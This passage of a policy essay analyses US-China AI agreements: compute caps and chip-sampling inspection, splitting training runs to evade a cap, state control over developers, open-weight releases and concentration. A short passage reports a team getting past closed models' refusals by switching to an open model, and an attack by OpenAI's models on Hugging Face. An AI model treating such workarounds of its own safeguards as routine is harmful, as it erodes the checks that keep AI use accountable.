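A cap of 10^26 would have stopped Grok 4 and left Qwen3-Max room to grow more than sixfold. China could have accepted it for all of its developers, however many there were, without changing anyone's plans. Because of the imbalance in chips, a cap that constrained both sides equally would have to allow American companies far larger runs, and Beijing would be unlikely to sign that.

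Chips also determine how much there is to inspect. At 40 percent of its peak speed, an Nvidia H100 does about 3.1 × 10^21 operations in 90 days. A run of 10^26 operations would therefore need about 32,500 H100s for 90 days and draw about 45 megawatts.

The table below shows how much effort an inspector can expect to need to find a forbidden training run of this size by sampling chips at random and using Shavit's snapshots. The American column counts only the chips of the five largest owners.

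| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | 1.9 million | 14.2 million |
| Most sites that could each break the cap in 90 days | 58 | about 440 |
| Chips to sample for a 95 percent chance of catching one run | about 175 | about 1,300 |

The calculation doesn't use the number of developers. Inspecting the United States would take more than seven times as much sampling, even though it has half as many developers in this example.

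The weak point is the list of chips. If inspectors didn't know about the 660,000 H100-equivalents that smugglers may have brought into China, those chips could be enough for 20 forbidden runs at once. American companies also keep many of their chips in other countries, whose governments would have to admit inspectors.

The number of developers could matter because several companies could together exceed the cap on a single model. One company could train a model with 9 × 10^25 operations, just under the cap, and publish the weights. Others could then continue the training in turn, each adding the same amount. Four companies could put 3.6 × 10^26 operations into the model this way, and eight could put in 7.2 × 10^26, more than Grok 4 used. The agreement can prevent this by counting the operations already used to train a model when someone resumes its training. It needs that rule anyway, because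 a single company could divide its own run in the same way.

### Can each government answer for its companies?

One view is that Beijing can commit all its developers to an agreement, while Washington can't commit any of its own. Chinese regulators already approve models before public release. A US treaty needs approval from two-thirds of the Senate, and a later president can drop an agreement that isn't a treaty. Before the September talks, Trump wrote, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Department of Justice. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told ThePrint that Chinese officials are also concerned about whether the United States regulates its most advanced models enough.

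The view is too strong, because Washington has already stopped a release within days. On June 12, 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the government sent the company an export control order restricting foreign access to Fable and Mythos. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 from the public, and the government later lifted the controls on it. A government could send the same order to eight companies as easily as to one. Export law gives Washington power over who can use a model, but it is less suited to limiting what a company trains for its own use.

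Other observers doubt that Beijing can make local governments obey, and those governments' continued race for data centres supports that doubt. Local disobedience is a serious objection to a compute cap, which depends on honest reports from data centres across the country. It is a weak objection to incident notification, because the frontier developers are a handful of well-known companies in a few large cities, and Beijing can give orders to their headquarters.

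An analyst can learn more from which officials take part in the talks. In the earlier dialogue, the Cyberspace Administration and the planning agency, which have power over Chinese developers, had only a supporting role on the Chinese team, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. In September, Treasury Secretary Bessent met a Chinese vice premier who handles trade. Neither the Treasury nor a trade negotiator normally supervises AI models, so another agency would have to carry out any promise they make.

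The definition of a frontier developer will also determine who has to comply. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* reports that Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows Chinese technology, expected the first talks to try to settle that definition. A training-compute threshold would cover fewer Chinese companies than a capability test.

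### Open releases and the number of developers

Some argue that Chinese companies' open releases matter more than how many companies there are. Most Chinese laboratories publish their models' weights, and by March 2026 Hugging Face alone hosted more than 100,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models, according to Luong. Cutting China's developers from eight to four would not affect copies that people already have, and one remaining developer could supply the world with the next model.

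The evidence supports this argument for any agreement about dangerous abilities. Even on private tests, open-weight models trail the best closed ones by less than a year, so an ability restricted only in closed models could soon reach the public through open ones. Open releases matter much less for agreements on incident notification, which depend on what developers report.

Getting China to restrict open releases would be hard. MacCarthy and Schonander expect Beijing to see such pressure as an attempt to hold back Chinese companies, which use open models to spread their technology. Such pressure would also conflict with American policy, since the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged open models for their "geostrategic value". American companies publish weights too, as Amazon did with Ergo, and a limit on Chinese releases alone would leave those models available.

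MiniMax's delay in publishing M4's weights and DeepSeek's new release policy make a narrow limit on publishing weights more plausible than a general one. An agreement could require all companies to test models before publishing their weights, and let them release those that pass. Eight competing developers would each worry more than a smaller group would about losing users to a rival that published sooner, so the number of developers affects whether they would comply without enforcement.

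### The case against concentration

Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, made nearly the opposite argument to the Security Council. He said control of AI by a few companies and countries is a bigger risk than powerful AI itself. When his team tried to defend Hugging Face against an attack by OpenAI's models, it first turned to closed American models, but their safeguards blocked the requests. The team then used an open model from China.

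The episode shows that a defender may need a model whose supplier can't refuse, but not that open models generally help defenders more than attackers. Delangue's company also benefits from open models because it hosts them. But his concern has support from governments outside the main rivalry. Pakistan's foreign minister warned the Council that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology".

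Safety rules can also concentrate the industry. Roytburg points out that extensive testing and verification are easiest for a few well-funded companies. Suppose tests for biological risk cost $2 million per model and a developer releases four models a year. The $8 million total would be about 2 percent of Zhipu's annual gross profit but only 0.03 percent of Anthropic's. The cost could keep a small start-up with no profit from releasing a model at all. Governments could avoid much of this effect by paying for the tests or running them in public laboratories.

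Delangue's objection applies less to the other two agreements. Reporting an incident places little burden on a small company. A compute cap restrains only the companies with the most chips, so it would tend to reduce their lead. Someone who fears concentration more than a race could reasonably support a cap and oppose a costly testing requirement.
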